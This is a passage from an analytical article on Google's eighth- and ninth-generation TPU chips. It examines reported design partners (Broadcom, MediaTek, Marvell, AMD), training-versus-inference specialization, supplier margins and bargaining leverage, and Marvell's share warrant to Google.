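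The cores would also take up space in the package. The 8i package already holds two compute dies, an input/output chiplet and eight HBM stacks, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*. If a CPU chiplet replaced one of the stacks, the chip would lose 36 GB of memory and an eighth of its memory bandwidth. Google's engineers said at Hot Chips that inference needs more HBM for each unit of computation. Google most recently used extra package space for the TPU 8i Max, which puts two 8i chips in one package, and it has not announced any CPU cores for that product.

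The 8i package may have room for CPU cores, because heise online noticed two further pieces of silicon in its corners that might only be there to stabilize it. Stacking could also put the cores above or below other silicon, and AMD's experience with SoIC would be most useful there.

But stacking makes cooling harder, because heat from the lower die has to pass through the one above it. The eighth-generation TPUs already need liquid cooling. ServeTheHome reports Google's rule of thumb that chips degrade about twice as fast for every 10 to 15°C rise in temperature. CPU cores would add only modestly to an accelerator's heat, and Google could run them at lower speeds. Slower cores would lose some of the single-core performance that Vellaisamy and colleagues found important at small batch sizes.

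Another objection is that supporting both AMD's x86 cores and Axion's Arm cores means building and testing the host software twice. The rest of the market may also be moving toward Arm. Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* lists another of the firm's reports, whose title forecasts that Arm will have 90% of the CPU market in servers with custom AI chips by 2029.

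There is still a reasonable case for x86. An RL environment is often a copy of an existing program, and a lot of business software was written for x86. Gibson relays that AMD promoted the 8tx's x86 compatibility. That system also shows that Google will accept a second instruction set when it has a reason to. But the long tool calls that run such programs gain the least from a shared package, so ordinary x86 servers could run them almost as well.

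Security could also be a problem. The sandbox runs model-written code, which may be faulty or harmful, and a hybrid would run it in the same package that holds the model's weights. Virtual machines can isolate the code from the weights, but they take longer to start than simple containers. Google could avoid the problem by running only trusted simulators on these cores.

### Triggerfish: a hybrid without AMD

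Google may already be getting a hybrid TPU from another company. On June 22, 2026, supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo wrote that MediaTek was Google's exclusive development partner for a ninth-generation TPU codenamed Triggerfish. According to Asianet Newsable, Kuo described it as an upgrade of another v9 chip, Humufish, with stronger inference for agents and reinforcement learning. Production would start in late 2027, and volumes would grow in 2028.

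The Tech Outlook reported that Kuo's list of changes included a new "simulation die", which would help with the "CPU wall", a shortage of CPU performance that holds back the accelerator. In *Google Taps MediaTek to Build TPUv9 “Triggerfish”*, Mujtaba cited a more explicit account from FundaAI, another research firm, which said MediaTek has added a CPU tile in the same package as the main compute die. TweakTown's *Google taps MediaTek to build its next Triggerfish TPU chip* also mentions a CPU tile.

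The simulation die and the CPU tile are probably the same part, since a CPU beside the accelerator could run the simulators used in RL. Mujtaba instead describes the tile as handling the switch between training and inference. That seems an odd reason to add a separate tile, because both eighth-generation chips can already do both. The reports don't give the number of cores or identify who designed them. Adding a few cores to direct the accelerator would be a much smaller change than adding enough to run hundreds of sandboxes.

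Google hasn't announced any v9 chip, so Triggerfish is also unconfirmed. But the reports about it are much more specific than the AMD rumors, and include a codename, a partner, a production date and a volume. They are also consistent with SemiAnalysis's statement that Google wants CPU cores in the package, although SemiAnalysis may have been referring to Triggerfish, in which case the reports may not be independent support for that statement.

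If the reports are right, Google doesn't need AMD to make a hybrid TPU, because MediaTek will have built one a generation earlier. This weakens Tom's Hardware's argument that Google might need something only a CPU maker like AMD could provide. tbreak says that Intel, another Google partner, has no comparable hybrid for data centers, but Google apparently chose MediaTek for Triggerfish even though MediaTek didn't have one either. AMD could still offer a better hybrid, with faster cores, x86 compatibility, or stacked chiplets that share memory as in the MI300A.

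Google also couldn't delay choosing a partner for v10 until it saw how well Triggerfish works. Designing and deploying an accelerator takes two to three years, and Triggerfish won't be available in large numbers until 2028. If Google has chosen AMD, it did so before it could know how much customers would use a hybrid.

Kuo's volume estimates suggest Google is being cautious about the hybrid. Kuo expects 1 to 2 million Triggerfish chips over the product's lifetime, compared with 4 to 5 million for Humufish, so the hybrid would be a sixth to a third of the combined total. If v10 followed the same pattern, a hybrid from AMD would be a sizable order but leave most of Google's TPUs to other partners.

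## Specialization: do different workloads need different vendors?

A hybrid TPU would be one more specialized chip in a line that Google has already divided. The eighth generation has one chip for training, the 8t, and another for inference, the 8i. Some commentators think this division also explains why Google has several design partners. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* (2026), for example, says that Google can give each partner the workload that suits its strengths. The full argument goes like this:

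1. Training, inference and agent work strain different parts of a chip.
2. Google therefore does better with separate chips than with one general chip.
3. Different vendors are best at different chips.
4. So Google should use several vendors.

Google's own figures give good support to the claims about chips. The claim about vendors has much less behind it.

### How training and inference use a chip

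Gupta and Mugazambi published the figures for the 8t and 8i. Google hasn't published full specifications for the TPU 8i Max, so Tom's Hardware derived most of the 8i Max numbers below by doubling those of the 8i.

| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i | TPU 8i Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Large-scale training | Inference and reinforcement learning | Agents with very long contexts |
| Peak 4-bit operations per second | 12.6 quadrillion | 10.1 quadrillion | About 20.2 quadrillion |
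| On-chip memory | 128 MB | 384 MB | About 768 MB |
| HBM capacity | 216 GB | 288 GB | Not published |
| HBM bandwidth | 6,528 GB/s | 8,601 GB/s | About 17,200 GB/s |
| Operations possible per byte read from HBM | About 1,930 | About 1,170 | About 1,170 |
| Network | 3D torus, up to 9,600 chips | Boardfly, up to 1,152 chips | Not published |

The 8t can do more arithmetic per second, and the 8i has more memory. Training needs a lot of arithmetic because it sends thousands of tokens through the model together, so the chip can read a weight from HBM once and use it for all of them. Each token needs one multiplication and one addition per weight, and a 4-bit weight takes up half a byte, so a byte of weights provides four operations per token. The 8t can do about 1,930 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so it has to use each weight for about 480 tokens (1,930 ÷ 4) to keep its arithmetic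 units busy, which is easy in training.

In inference, a model generates its answer one token at a time. With a single user, the chip has to read all the weights for every token, and it uses each weight only once per read. If the weights take up 200 GB, reading them takes 31 milliseconds on an 8t and 23 on an 8i, which limits the chips to about 33 and 43 tokens a second, however fast they multiply. Serving many users together helps because the chip can read the weights once and use them for everyone. The 8i needs about 290 users to keep its arithmetic units busy, and the 8t needs about 480.

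Each user needs a separate KV cache, though, which stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in a conversation so that the model doesn't repeat work. Vahdat says Google sized the 8i's on-chip memory to fit the KV caches of reasoning models, and that this keeps a model's "active working set entirely on-chip". That can't be true of a large model's weights, because the 8i has 750 times as much HBM as on-chip memory. Gupta and Mugazambi claim only that the chip can hold a larger KV cache than its predecessor.

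The networks differ too. In a 3D torus, each chip connects to its neighbors in a three-dimensional grid, and each row wraps around to form a ring. The farthest chip is halfway around the ring in every dimension, so in a grid of 8 × 8 × 16 chips a message needs up to 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. The torus works well for training conventional models, in which chips mostly exchange data with their neighbors. But many current models are mixtures of experts, which send each token to a few specialized parts of the model, and those parts could be on any chip. Google's Boardfly layout joins four chips on a board, eight boards in a group and up to 36 groups in a pod, with many direct links between groups, so no message needs more than seven hops. Gupta and Mugazambi say Boardfly cuts delays by up to half for communication-heavy work.

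Google also gave the chips different specialized circuits. The 8t has SparseCores, which look up scattered entries in very large tables, a common task in recommendation systems. The 8i instead has a circuit for combining results from different cores, a step a model repeats many times for every token it generates.

Agent work mostly adds to the demands of inference. An agent may take hundreds of steps, each waiting for the one before, and its history keeps growing. If the KV cache uses, say, 100 kilobytes per token, a history of a million tokens takes up 100 GB. Reading that for each new token would take about 12 milliseconds on an 8i and 6 on the two-chip 8i Max. Two separate 8i chips could also split the reading, so the advantage of the Max is mainly density. Google Cloud says the Max fits twice the silicon into the same rack space.

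### Whether two chips beat one

Google says the 8t gives up to 2.7 times the performance per dollar of Ironwood in large-scale training, and that the 8i gives up to 80% more in inference. Both figures are relative to an older chip, so they include improvements that a single eighth-generation chip would also have had, such as 4-bit arithmetic, which The Next Web says Ironwood lacks. Google hasn't published a comparison with a single general-purpose design, and Vahdat acknowledges that both chips can run various workloads.

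Going by the specifications, training a model on the 8i would give up 20% of the 8t's peak compute, and running inference on the 8t would give up 24% of the 8i's memory bandwidth. A compromise chip would presumably lose less in each case. The on-chip memory and the special circuits add to the difference, but the benefit of splitting the generation into two chips is probably well below the gains over Ironwood.

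Even a small benefit can pay for a second design at Google's volumes. As a hypothetical example, if the second design cost $500 million and saved 5% on chips that cost $5,000 each, Google would recover the money after two million chips. The Next Web cites a projection of 4.3 million TPUs in 2026 and 10 million in 2027.

But a new workload doesn't always need a new chip. The TPU 8tx, the confidential system with AMD hosts, uses the training chip mainly for inference. According to Tom's Hardware, Google connected those chips with Boardfly instead of a torus. Counting the 8i Max, Google has four systems made from two chips, and Tom's Hardware says this approach can deliver a specialized system in months instead of years. Google may also partly reverse the split between training and inference chips, since TweakTown describes Triggerfish, the reported hybrid from MediaTek, as a single chip for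 both.

### Which company worked on which chip

Most reports say Broadcom worked on the training chip and MediaTek on the inference chip. Mujtaba's *Google Splits TPUv8 Strategy Into Two Chips* relayed this from the Taiwanese outlet UDN shortly before the launch, and The Next Web gives the same account. Google's announcements don't name a partner for either chip.

Other reports have it the other way around. A week after the launch, Counterpoint Research listed the 8t as MediaTek's project. GMT8 Press' *"Double supplier" strategy formed* relays a report that Google was designing the 8t's compute cores itself while Broadcom designed the 8i's, with MediaTek responsible for input/output chips and back-end work. On MediaTek's April 2026 earnings call, Sunny Lin of the bank UBS said that, judging by the customer's launch, MediaTek's project "should be for training", and called this a bit surprising.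 MediaTek's chief executive, Rick Tsai, didn't confirm or deny it, but replied that both chips could do the job and that the difference between training and inference was secondary.

The hardware also suggests that most reports have the two chips the wrong way around. The Next Web describes Broadcom's chip, codenamed Sunfish, as having two compute dies and eight HBM stacks. It gives MediaTek's Zebrafish one compute die and six stacks. A stack of the type it describes holds 36 GB, so Sunfish would have 288 GB and Zebrafish 216 GB. In Google's figures, the inference chip has 288 GB and the training chip 216 GB. The number of dies fits the same pattern, since Gupta and Mugazambi give the 8i two core dies and heise online describes the 8t as having one compute die. (heise online counts only four HBM stacks on the 8t, but each would then have to be about 50% faster than a stack on the 8i.)

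If The Next Web is right about the codenames and partners, Broadcom worked on the inference chip and MediaTek on the training chip. This is inferred from the chips' specifications, and neither company has confirmed it. But it explains the die counts, the memory sizes and Lin's surprise, none of which the usual account explains.

Reports also conflict on dates and manufacturing. The Next Web says TSMC will make both chips on its 2-nanometer process, with a target of late 2027, but Vahdat said in April that both would be generally available in 2026. Blackwood (2026) reports in *MediaTek’s Q3’26 financial results* that MediaTek started shipping its first AI accelerator in September, although Google Cloud still lists both chips as "coming soon".

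The 2-nanometer claim is also doubtful. On a call in April, MediaTek described a phone chip due by the end of September as its first 2-nanometer product, which suggests that the accelerator uses an older process. An analyst on the call referred to MediaTek's next accelerator as the 2-nanometer one. The Next Web may have mistaken the successor's date and process for those of the eighth generation.

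### What MediaTek does and what Google keeps

MediaTek is best known for phone chips. News of its work for Google came out in March 2025. Google reportedly gave it the input/output circuits, which manage communication between the main processor and the parts around it. Jon Peddie Research says Google would keep control of the architecture. Laoyaoba, a Chinese technology site that relayed the March report, adds that MediaTek would handle quality control and place the orders with TSMC.

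MediaTek does more than license a circuit block, since it also helps get the chip made, but it does less than Broadcom traditionally has if Google lays out the compute die itself. GMT8 Press says MediaTek also provides "backend design services", which it explains as packaging. Engineers normally use that term for physical design, which involves a very different amount of work.

The 2025 reports linked MediaTek to the seventh generation, and The Next Web says MediaTek has already delivered input/output modules for Ironwood. MediaTek's statements don't fit this well, because it calls the chip that began shipping in September 2026 its first AI accelerator, and Ironwood was already on sale by then. The 2025 report also gave 2026 as the expected production year, so that report was probably about an eighth-generation chip.

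MediaTek may do more on its next chip. On the April call, Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs asked whether the company could also take on the compute die, now that it had proved its SerDes and input/output technology. Tsai wouldn't discuss a customer's architecture, but said MediaTek was adding more value in silicon and packaging and would charge more for the second chip.

The company has raised its forecasts repeatedly. The first row below comes from Reuters' *Taiwan's MediaTek targets billions in AI accelerator chip revenue by 2027* (2025), the second from the April call, and the last from Blackwood. The July market size comes from the Taipei Times (2026), and the new target share comes from TrendForce.

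| Date of forecast | AI accelerator revenue for 2026 | Expectation for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1 billion | Several billion dollars |
| April 2026 | About $2 billion, in the fourth quarter | 10–15% of a $70–80 billion market, or $7–12 billion |
| July 2026 | More than $2 billion | 15–20% of an $80 billion market, or $12–16 billion |
| October 2026 | $2.5 billion, in the fourth quarter | About $16 billion, around 20% of the market |

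The forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026 is fairly solid because MediaTek is already shipping the chip. The 2027 figure depends on how much manufacturing capacity MediaTek can get. If it comes close to that figure, MediaTek, Google's second design partner, will be a large supplier well before any v10 chip exists.

MediaTek still refers only to a "US hyperscale customer" or a major customer. TrendForce noted in August that the company had never confirmed its TPU business, and accounts of its October results don't report it naming Google either, though they do name Alphabet, Google's parent company, as an investor. Alphabet and Nvidia both bought convertible bonds, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares, in MediaTek's $3.9 billion sale. *MediaTek targets global AI leadership as Nvidia invests US$3.5 billion* (Liu, 2026) puts Nvidia's purchase at $3.5 billion, which leaves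 at most $0.4 billion for Alphabet. Alphabet's investment is consistent with its being a customer but doesn't prove it, since Nvidia invested far more.

### The chips still to come

MediaTek's second accelerator is probably Humufish. Counterpoint Research calls it v8e, as does Kuo in *Ming-Chi Kuo on Intel's EMIB-T packaging for Google TPU v8e (Humufish)*, but the reports about Triggerfish place it in the ninth generation. Kuo expects production in the second half of 2027. MediaTek said in April that its second chip would enter mass production by the end of 2027, and in October it gave the date as the first quarter of 2028. Liu (2026) reports in *MediaTek pins second ASIC project and customer to 2028* that the company was responding to rumors of a delay and said the project remained on track. Both dates could be right if production starts slowly.

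With Humufish, Google may take over more of the production as well. Kuo calls the arrangement "semi-COT". Under customer-owned tooling (COT), the customer orders its own silicon from the foundry instead of buying finished chips from a design partner. Kuo says TSMC would prefer MediaTek to place the orders for the main compute die, which implies that Google could place them itself.

Marvell's reported projects include a different kind of chip, a "memory processing unit" that would work alongside TPUs. Mujtaba, in *Google Reportedly Pulls Marvell Into a Two-Chip TPU Plan*, quotes a report from The Information that Google was in talks with Marvell about this chip and a new TPU for inference. The Information cited two people with direct knowledge of the talks. Mujtaba suggests the memory unit would take over some of the TPU's memory demands. That would make sense for inference, where reading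 data is often the bottleneck, but the report doesn't explain how the chip would work. Google and Marvell have since made a broader agreement on custom AI chips, which also gives Google an option to buy Marvell shares. TrendForce's summary of the deal mentions technologies tied to the TPU but neither of these two chips.

AMD isn't the only candidate for the tenth-generation TPU (v10). TrendForce's *MediaTek Advances 400G SerDes on 2nm* (2026) relays a report that MediaTek is developing faster links partly to bid for v10. The headline of Liu (2026), *Google's TPU v10 turns multi-vendor, deepening MediaTek's ASIC role*, also presents v10 as the work of several companies. Broadcom's long-term agreement also covers future TPUs.

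| Chip | Purpose | Reported design partner | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU 8t | Training | Broadcom in most reports; MediaTek according to Counterpoint Research | Google has announced the chip but not the partner |
| TPU 8i | Inference and reinforcement learning | MediaTek in most reports; Broadcom according to GMT8 Press | Google has announced the chip but not the partner |
| Humufish (v8e or v9) | Not clearly reported | MediaTek | Analysts' reports; MediaTek confirms a second chip for its main customer without naming either |
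| Triggerfish (v9) | Inference for agents and reinforcement learning | MediaTek | Analysts' reports |
| Memory processing unit | Works alongside TPUs | Marvell | Anonymous sources on early talks |
| Another inference TPU | Inference | Marvell | Anonymous sources on early talks |
| v10 chips | Possibly a hybrid with CPU cores | AMD for one of them; MediaTek reportedly preparing to bid | Market chatter about AMD; industry sources on MediaTek |

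### Could Broadcom build them all?

The main objection to the argument is that Google could split its chips by workload and still use Broadcom for all of them. JPMorgan credited Broadcom with seven generations of TPU. Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy* calls the eighth generation the first with two distinct chips. But Google also sold the fifth in two versions, a smaller v5e and a larger v5p, and didn't need two partners to do it.

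The division of labor strengthens the objection. The 8t and 8i differ mostly in architecture, such as the amount of on-chip memory, the balance between arithmetic and bandwidth, and the special circuits. Google decides these. A design partner contributes fast links, physical design and packaging, which both chips need, so it is hard to see why one company would be much better at training chips and another at inference chips. Tsai's remark that the difference is second-order supports this.

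The reported reasons for choosing MediaTek don't involve a workload either. Laoyaoba relays that Google chose the company partly because it charged less per chip than Broadcom and had close ties to TSMC. Commentators have linked MediaTek with cheap inference chips, but if it worked on the 8t, Google gave it the training chip.

One reply is that even Broadcom has a limited number of engineers. If a TPU takes three years to develop, Google has three in progress at any time if it starts one design a year, and six if it starts two. Broadcom also designs chips for Meta and OpenAI, and experienced teams take years to build. MediaTek has had to make similar choices. Asked in April about making server CPUs, its chief financial officer, David Ku, said the company would concentrate on custom accelerators for at least the next two to three years. Limited engineering capacity is a good reason to expect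 Google to want more partners as it develops more chips. But there is no public evidence that Broadcom has turned down TPU work because it lacked engineers, and Google could have paid it to expand.

Separate partners can also keep a problem with one chip from delaying another. According to FundaAI, a failed tape-out in the second half of 2025 delayed Zebrafish by several months. A company responsible for both chips might have moved engineers from the other project to work on the late one. With two companies, the other project could continue as planned. Because both chips can run either kind of work, Google could also have used one to cover part of a shortage of the other. However, Google has to coordinate two partners, and a company new to large AI chips may make mistakes that Broadcom wouldn't.

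A third possible reason is that one vendor has a circuit block the others can't match. TrendForce relays a Commercial Times report that MediaTek won a major share of v9 orders with its 336G SerDes, a link that carries 336 gigabits a second on each lane. Its 400G and 448G versions, which it expects to finish in the second half of 2027, could help it win v10 work. But Broadcom and Marvell also make SerDes, so MediaTek's advantage would come from having the right version ready in time, and it could lose that advantage by the next generation.

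AMD has a stronger case for supplying a block that is hard to replace. Only AMD and Intel sell current high-performance x86 server processors, so if Google wants x86 cores inside a TPU's package, neither Broadcom nor MediaTek can supply a design of its own. That is a reason to use AMD for the CPU part of a hybrid, but not to have it lay out a whole TPU.

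## Bargaining leverage: what a second supplier is worth to Google

Price may explain Google's growing list of partners better than specialization does. Google reportedly chose MediaTek partly because MediaTek charged less per chip than Broadcom. A supplier that could lose orders has a reason to cut its price, and how far it has to cut depends on how easily Google could do without it.

Google could switch most easily if it had a second source, meaning another company able to make the same chip or an interchangeable one. Instead, it mostly has multi-sourcing, with different companies working on different chips. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts on a September 2026 call that the company was shipping the TPU 8i ahead of "the MediaTek version v8t", according to Statementdog's transcript, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. So Broadcom worked on the inference chip and MediaTek on the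 training chip, which fits the chips' memory sizes but contradicts most press reports.

### Why interchangeable parts give more leverage

AMD was once a second supplier of Intel's processors. IBM used an Intel processor in its first PC, released in 1981, but didn't want to depend on a single supplier. In 1982 Intel agreed to let AMD make and sell the same family of processors. A PC maker that disliked Intel's price could then buy from AMD without changing its circuit boards or software. Intel launched its 386 processor in 1985 but refused to give AMD the design. AMD didn't sell its own version until 1991, so until then PC makers had almost no alternative to Intel's.

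*Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (Farrell and Gallini, 1988) offers an explanation for why Intel helped a competitor. Customers often have to invest in a product before using it, for example by writing software for a processor. Once they have, a sole supplier can raise the price, and customers who foresee this may never invest. A supplier that licenses a competitor gives up some later profit but convinces customers that prices will stay reasonable, so it may earn more overall.

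*Second Sourcing and the Experience Curve* (Anton and Yao, 1987) models defense purchases from the buyer's side. One company develops a weapon and, by making the first batch, learns to produce it more cheaply. The government then invites a second company to bid against the developer for the rest. The second company has less experience and may well lose, but its bid limits what the developer can charge. The government can also switch to a different weapon that costs even more. That threat is weaker than a rival bid, but it still reduces what the developer can gain by exaggerating its costs.

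Google is closer to having two substitute chips than two suppliers of the same chip. Its training chip, the 8t, and its inference chip, the 8i, can each do the other's work, but less well. When memory bandwidth limits inference, as it often does, Google would need about 132 8t chips to replace 100 8i chips, because the 8i has 1.32 times the bandwidth. If an 8t cost a hypothetical $8,000, Broadcom could charge about $10,500 for an 8i before Google saved money by switching. A second source selling an identical 8i for $8,000 would hold Broadcom to about $8,000. The gap between those two prices would be wider in practice, because the extra training chips would also need power, racks and host processors.

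However, a second source for the 8i would be expensive to set up. Google owns the architecture, but Broadcom owns its SerDes and other circuit blocks. Another company would have to replace those blocks, repeat the physical design and test the result. Multi-sourcing avoids this duplication, because Google needs a separate design for each chip anyway.

The two approaches also give Google leverage at different times. Before Google awards the contract for a new chip, any capable company can bid for it. Once a partner has worked on the chip for two years, replacing that partner means a long delay unless a second source is ready. Multi-sourcing therefore helps mostly at the bidding stage.

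This still restrains prices, because partners soon have to compete for the next chip. DIGITIMES's *TPU成雲端AI晶片市場二把手 聯發科拚上位ASIC獨家供應商* (2026) says that Google now launches new TPUs every year, and that supply-chain sources rank it steadily among the top three customers. A partner that overcharges on one chip risks losing a very large order for the next. But the article's headline describes MediaTek as trying to become an exclusive supplier. If each partner has one chip to itself, Google has several suppliers but no alternative for any particular chip once production starts.

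### What a lower margin would save

A supplier's gross margin, m, is the share of the price left after the cost of making the product. If a chip costs c to make, its price is

p = c / (1 − m)

Suppose a TPU costs $4,000 to make, including its memory, and the supplier earns a 60% margin. The price is then $4,000 ÷ 0.4 = $10,000. Now suppose a second source leads the supplier to accept a lower margin, but adding that source costs Google $500 million in duplicated engineering. These figures are invented, though a 60% margin is plausible for Broadcom, judging by its accounts.

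| Margin | Price per chip | Saving per chip | Chips needed to repay $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $10,000 | None | Not applicable |
| 59% | $9,756 | $244 | 2,050,000 |
| 55% | $8,889 | $1,111 | 450,000 |
| 50% | $8,000 | $2,000 | 250,000 |
| 40% | $6,667 | $3,333 | 150,000 |

A ten-point fall in the margin, from 60% to 50%, cuts the price by 20%, because the same cost then makes up 50% of the price instead of 40%. Google gains more from each point when the margin starts higher.

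In January 2026, TrendForce cited a forecast from Taiwan's Commercial Times of 5 million TPUs in 2027 and 7 million in 2028. At 5 million a year, a ten-point fall would cover the engineering bill in less than three weeks, and a one-point fall would take about five months.

The second supplier doesn't have to make the chip as cheaply as the first. If its unit cost were 10% higher, at $4,400, and it also took a 50% margin, it would charge $8,800. If Google bought a fifth of its chips from the second supplier and the rest from the original one at $8,000, the average price would be $8,160. Google would then need to buy about 272,000 chips to repay the bill, instead of 250,000.

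The numbers leave out some harder-to-measure costs. Google would need engineers to check a second version of the chip, and it would have to do extra testing to run both versions in its data centers. The current supplier might also guess that the second source wasn't ready and refuse to lower its price. Even so, at Google's volumes, the engineering cost alone is not a good reason to stay with one supplier.

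Google can also save money by buying high-bandwidth memory (HBM) itself, which doesn't depend on having a second source. Broadcom's turnkey service includes buying the HBM, and Counterpoint Research says Broadcom adds a 15–20% markup. Counterpoint believes avoiding this markup is Google's main reason for the MediaTek arrangement, in which Google designs the compute die and buys the memory itself. If the HBM for one TPU cost $2,000, the markup would be $300 to $400, or $1.5 billion to $2 billion on 5 million chips.

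Google could in principle ask Broadcom for the same terms, and having MediaTek as an alternative would strengthen its position. Morgan Stanley doubts that the full saving will materialize. According to Zhitong Finance's *MediaTek is worried about suppressing Broadcom (AVGO.US) stock prices* (2026), the bank argues that Broadcom has already secured HBM supply under its existing contracts, and that Google would lose this advantage by buying memory itself.

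### What Broadcom's accounts show

Broadcom doesn't publish its margin on TPUs, but it has disclosed enough for a rough estimate. On the June 2026 earnings call, then-finance chief Kirsten Spears put the gross margin of the whole semiconductor division at about 70% (MarketBeat, *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*). She said that TPUs, other custom chips and some wireless products have lower margins than that, while AI networking has "very rich margins".

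In September, Spears's successor, Amie Thuener, first gave the division's gross margin as 76% and later corrected it to 67%. The corrected figure matches the sum of the division's operating margin, 61%, and its operating expenses, 6% of revenue.

The estimate in the last row below assumes that everything in the division except custom accelerators earned 80%.

| | Reported in June 2026 | Reported in September 2026 |
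|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor revenue | $15.0 billion | $20.8 billion |
| AI chip revenue | $10.8 billion | $16.7 billion |
| Custom accelerators' share of AI chip revenue | Just over 60% | 73% |
| Division's gross margin | About 70% | About 67% |
| Estimated margin on custom accelerators | About 57% | About 58% |

The 80% is a guess, and with 75% the estimates would be about 63% and 61%. Either way, the accelerator margin barely changes between the two quarters. As Thuener said, the division's margin fell mainly because accelerators made up more of its sales. So there is no sign yet that Google's other partners have forced Broadcom to cut its prices.

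A falling margin wouldn't prove it. Thuener also blamed the growing amount of memory in each accelerator. If memory for the $10,000 chip became $1,000 more expensive and Broadcom passed on that increase with a 20% markup, Google would pay $1,200 more, or $11,200. Broadcom's margin would fall from 60% to 55%, even though it would earn $200 more on each chip.

The accounts also can't reflect contracts that haven't come into force. Most of the TPUs Broadcom shipped in these two quarters were Ironwoods, and Google and Broadcom probably agreed on the price well before MediaTek had a working chip.

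### What Google has promised Broadcom

Broadcom's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) describes a long-term agreement with Google to develop and supply future generations of TPUs. It also describes a supply assurance agreement for networking and other components in Google's next AI racks "through up to 2031". The filing's wording seems to apply that date only to the supply assurance agreement, although Reuters' *Broadcom signs long-term deal to develop Google’s custom AI chips* (2026) applies it to both. The filing gives no volumes or prices.

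On the June call, Blayne Curtis of the investment bank Jefferies asked whether the agreement promised Broadcom a fixed amount or a share of Google's orders. Tan called it "a commitment that is very substantial in dollars". He said Broadcom would like to win every TPU design, but that with demand growing so fast, "we fully expect that there'll be some diversity of sources for them."

Tan accepted that Google would use other suppliers but attributed this to growth, and didn't mention price or say that Broadcom had lost any particular chip. Press accounts made this sound like a bigger concession than it was. DIGITIMES's *Google TPU orders shift as MediaTek, Marvell, and Broadcom split market* reported that Broadcom had acknowledged it would not win all of Google's orders, and Zhitong Finance wrote that Broadcom would lose its exclusive position.

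By September Tan's tone was more combative. Tan said Broadcom planned to deliver "multi-tens of billions of dollars" of TPUs a year under the agreement. Tan cited MediaTek's chip to argue that rivals would struggle to match Broadcom, because MediaTek had started first and was still behind. Tan has an obvious interest in saying so, and MediaTek began shipping its accelerator in September, which put it months behind rather than a generation, but a late rival is still a weaker threat than one that delivers on time.

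The strongest objection to the leverage argument is that Google has already committed itself. A buyer that has promised to spend tens of billions of dollars with a supplier can't credibly threaten to leave. Before the April agreement, Ma, Gardizy and Victor reported in The Information, in *To Reduce AI Costs, Google Wants to Ditch Broadcom*, that Google executives had discussed dropping Broadcom as early as 2027 and designing TPUs entirely in-house, citing a source with direct knowledge. The expected saving was in the billions of dollars. Google instead signed up for several more generations with Broadcom.

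Google may have used the threat, and MediaTek's progress, to get better terms in April, though one could also read this as a failed threat. If Google did get better terms, the benefit of having several partners is already in the contract, where outsiders can't see it. An unnamed expert interviewed for Third Bridge's *Google* similarly says that Google wants to reduce Broadcom's "hefty tax" while keeping Broadcom as its main partner.

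If Google committed to spending a set amount rather than buying a set number of chips, it still gains from a lower price. With $20 billion, it could buy 2 million TPUs at $10,000 each or 2.5 million at $8,000. Neither company has published the terms that determine whether Google can still negotiate the price. Google is presumably free to use other suppliers for anything beyond the committed amount, and its demand is growing quickly.

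Google's leverage is also limited by Broadcom's other customers, because leverage depends on what each company would lose if the other walked away. Tan said demand exceeded the $115 billion of AI revenue that Broadcom expects in fiscal 2027. Anthropic is on track to be Broadcom's largest customer for custom accelerators that year and in 2028, when OpenAI would be second and Google third at best. If Google moved an order to MediaTek, Broadcom might sell the same manufacturing capacity to someone else.

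Google still has some leverage over Broadcom through Anthropic, because the chips Broadcom supplies to Anthropic are TPUs, and Broadcom can't develop the next ones without Google's architecture.

Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked on the September call why Google wasn't taking more of Broadcom's chips when Google says it is short of them. Tan mostly talked about how Anthropic and OpenAI pay for theirs. Google may have been moving orders to MediaTek, or Broadcom may not have had more to sell. Liu (2026), in *MediaTek, Marvell, Broadcom battle for ASIC supply through 2028*, reports that design partners now compete for wafers, packaging and memory as well as for designs, so a low bid is worth little if the bidder can't deliver.

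### The Marvell agreement and its warrant

Google's agreement with Marvell is unusual because part of what Google gets in return for its orders is public. Marvell reported in a regulatory filing on August 19, 2026 that the companies had signed a commercial agreement on July 29. It covers custom chips that "attach to the TPU ecosystem": AI inference accelerators, storage controllers, network interface controllers, memory interface controllers and near-memory compute (calculation done close to where the data is stored).

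On August 18, Marvell also gave Google a warrant, which is a right to buy new shares from a company at a fixed price. Some reports said Google issued it, but Marvell did, and Google doesn't have to use it. Google can buy up to 58,970,907 Marvell shares at $206.58 each until August 18, 2033, once the right to buy them has vested. There are two vesting conditions:

- The right to buy 1,360,867 shares vests in equal quarterly installments over the first year, whatever Google orders.
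- The rest vests in 240 equal tranches of about 240,000 shares, one for each $500 million of revenue that Marvell earns from the custom chips by the end of its fiscal year 2033.

Google and its affiliates would have to buy $120 billion of chips (240 × $500 million) to get every share, the total given in the title of Futurum Group's *Marvell Attaches Across Google’s TPU Stack With a Warrant Vesting Toward $120B* (2026). The filing describes the purchases as "discretionary", so the warrant doesn't oblige Google to buy anything.

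The warrant works like a volume discount whose size depends on Marvell's share price. If Marvell's shares trade at price P, Google can buy a tranche at $206.58 a share and sell it at P. Its gain per tranche is about 240,042 × (P − $206.58).

| Marvell's share price | Google's gain per tranche | Gain as a share of the $500 million spent |
|---|---|---|
| $206.58 or less | None | 0% |
| $216.62 | $2.4 million | 0.5% |
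| $300 | $22.4 million | 4.5% |
| $413.16 (twice the fixed price) | $49.6 million | 9.9% |

The $216.62 is the August 28 closing price from Google Finance's *Marvell Technology Inc*. Marvell's shares fell 10% that day, wiping out about 70% of the gain Google could have made by exercising the warrant and selling at the previous day's price. But the warrant is worth more than the gain from exercising it immediately, because Google can wait up to seven years for a better price.

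The warrant returns part of a supplier's gain to its customer. A large order from Google makes Marvell more profitable and should raise its share price. Marvell's existing shareholders would otherwise keep all of that increase, but the warrant gives Google some of it. When Marvell issues the new shares, it dilutes existing shareholders, leaving each with a smaller part of the company. Marvell doesn't have to cut its official price or spend cash.

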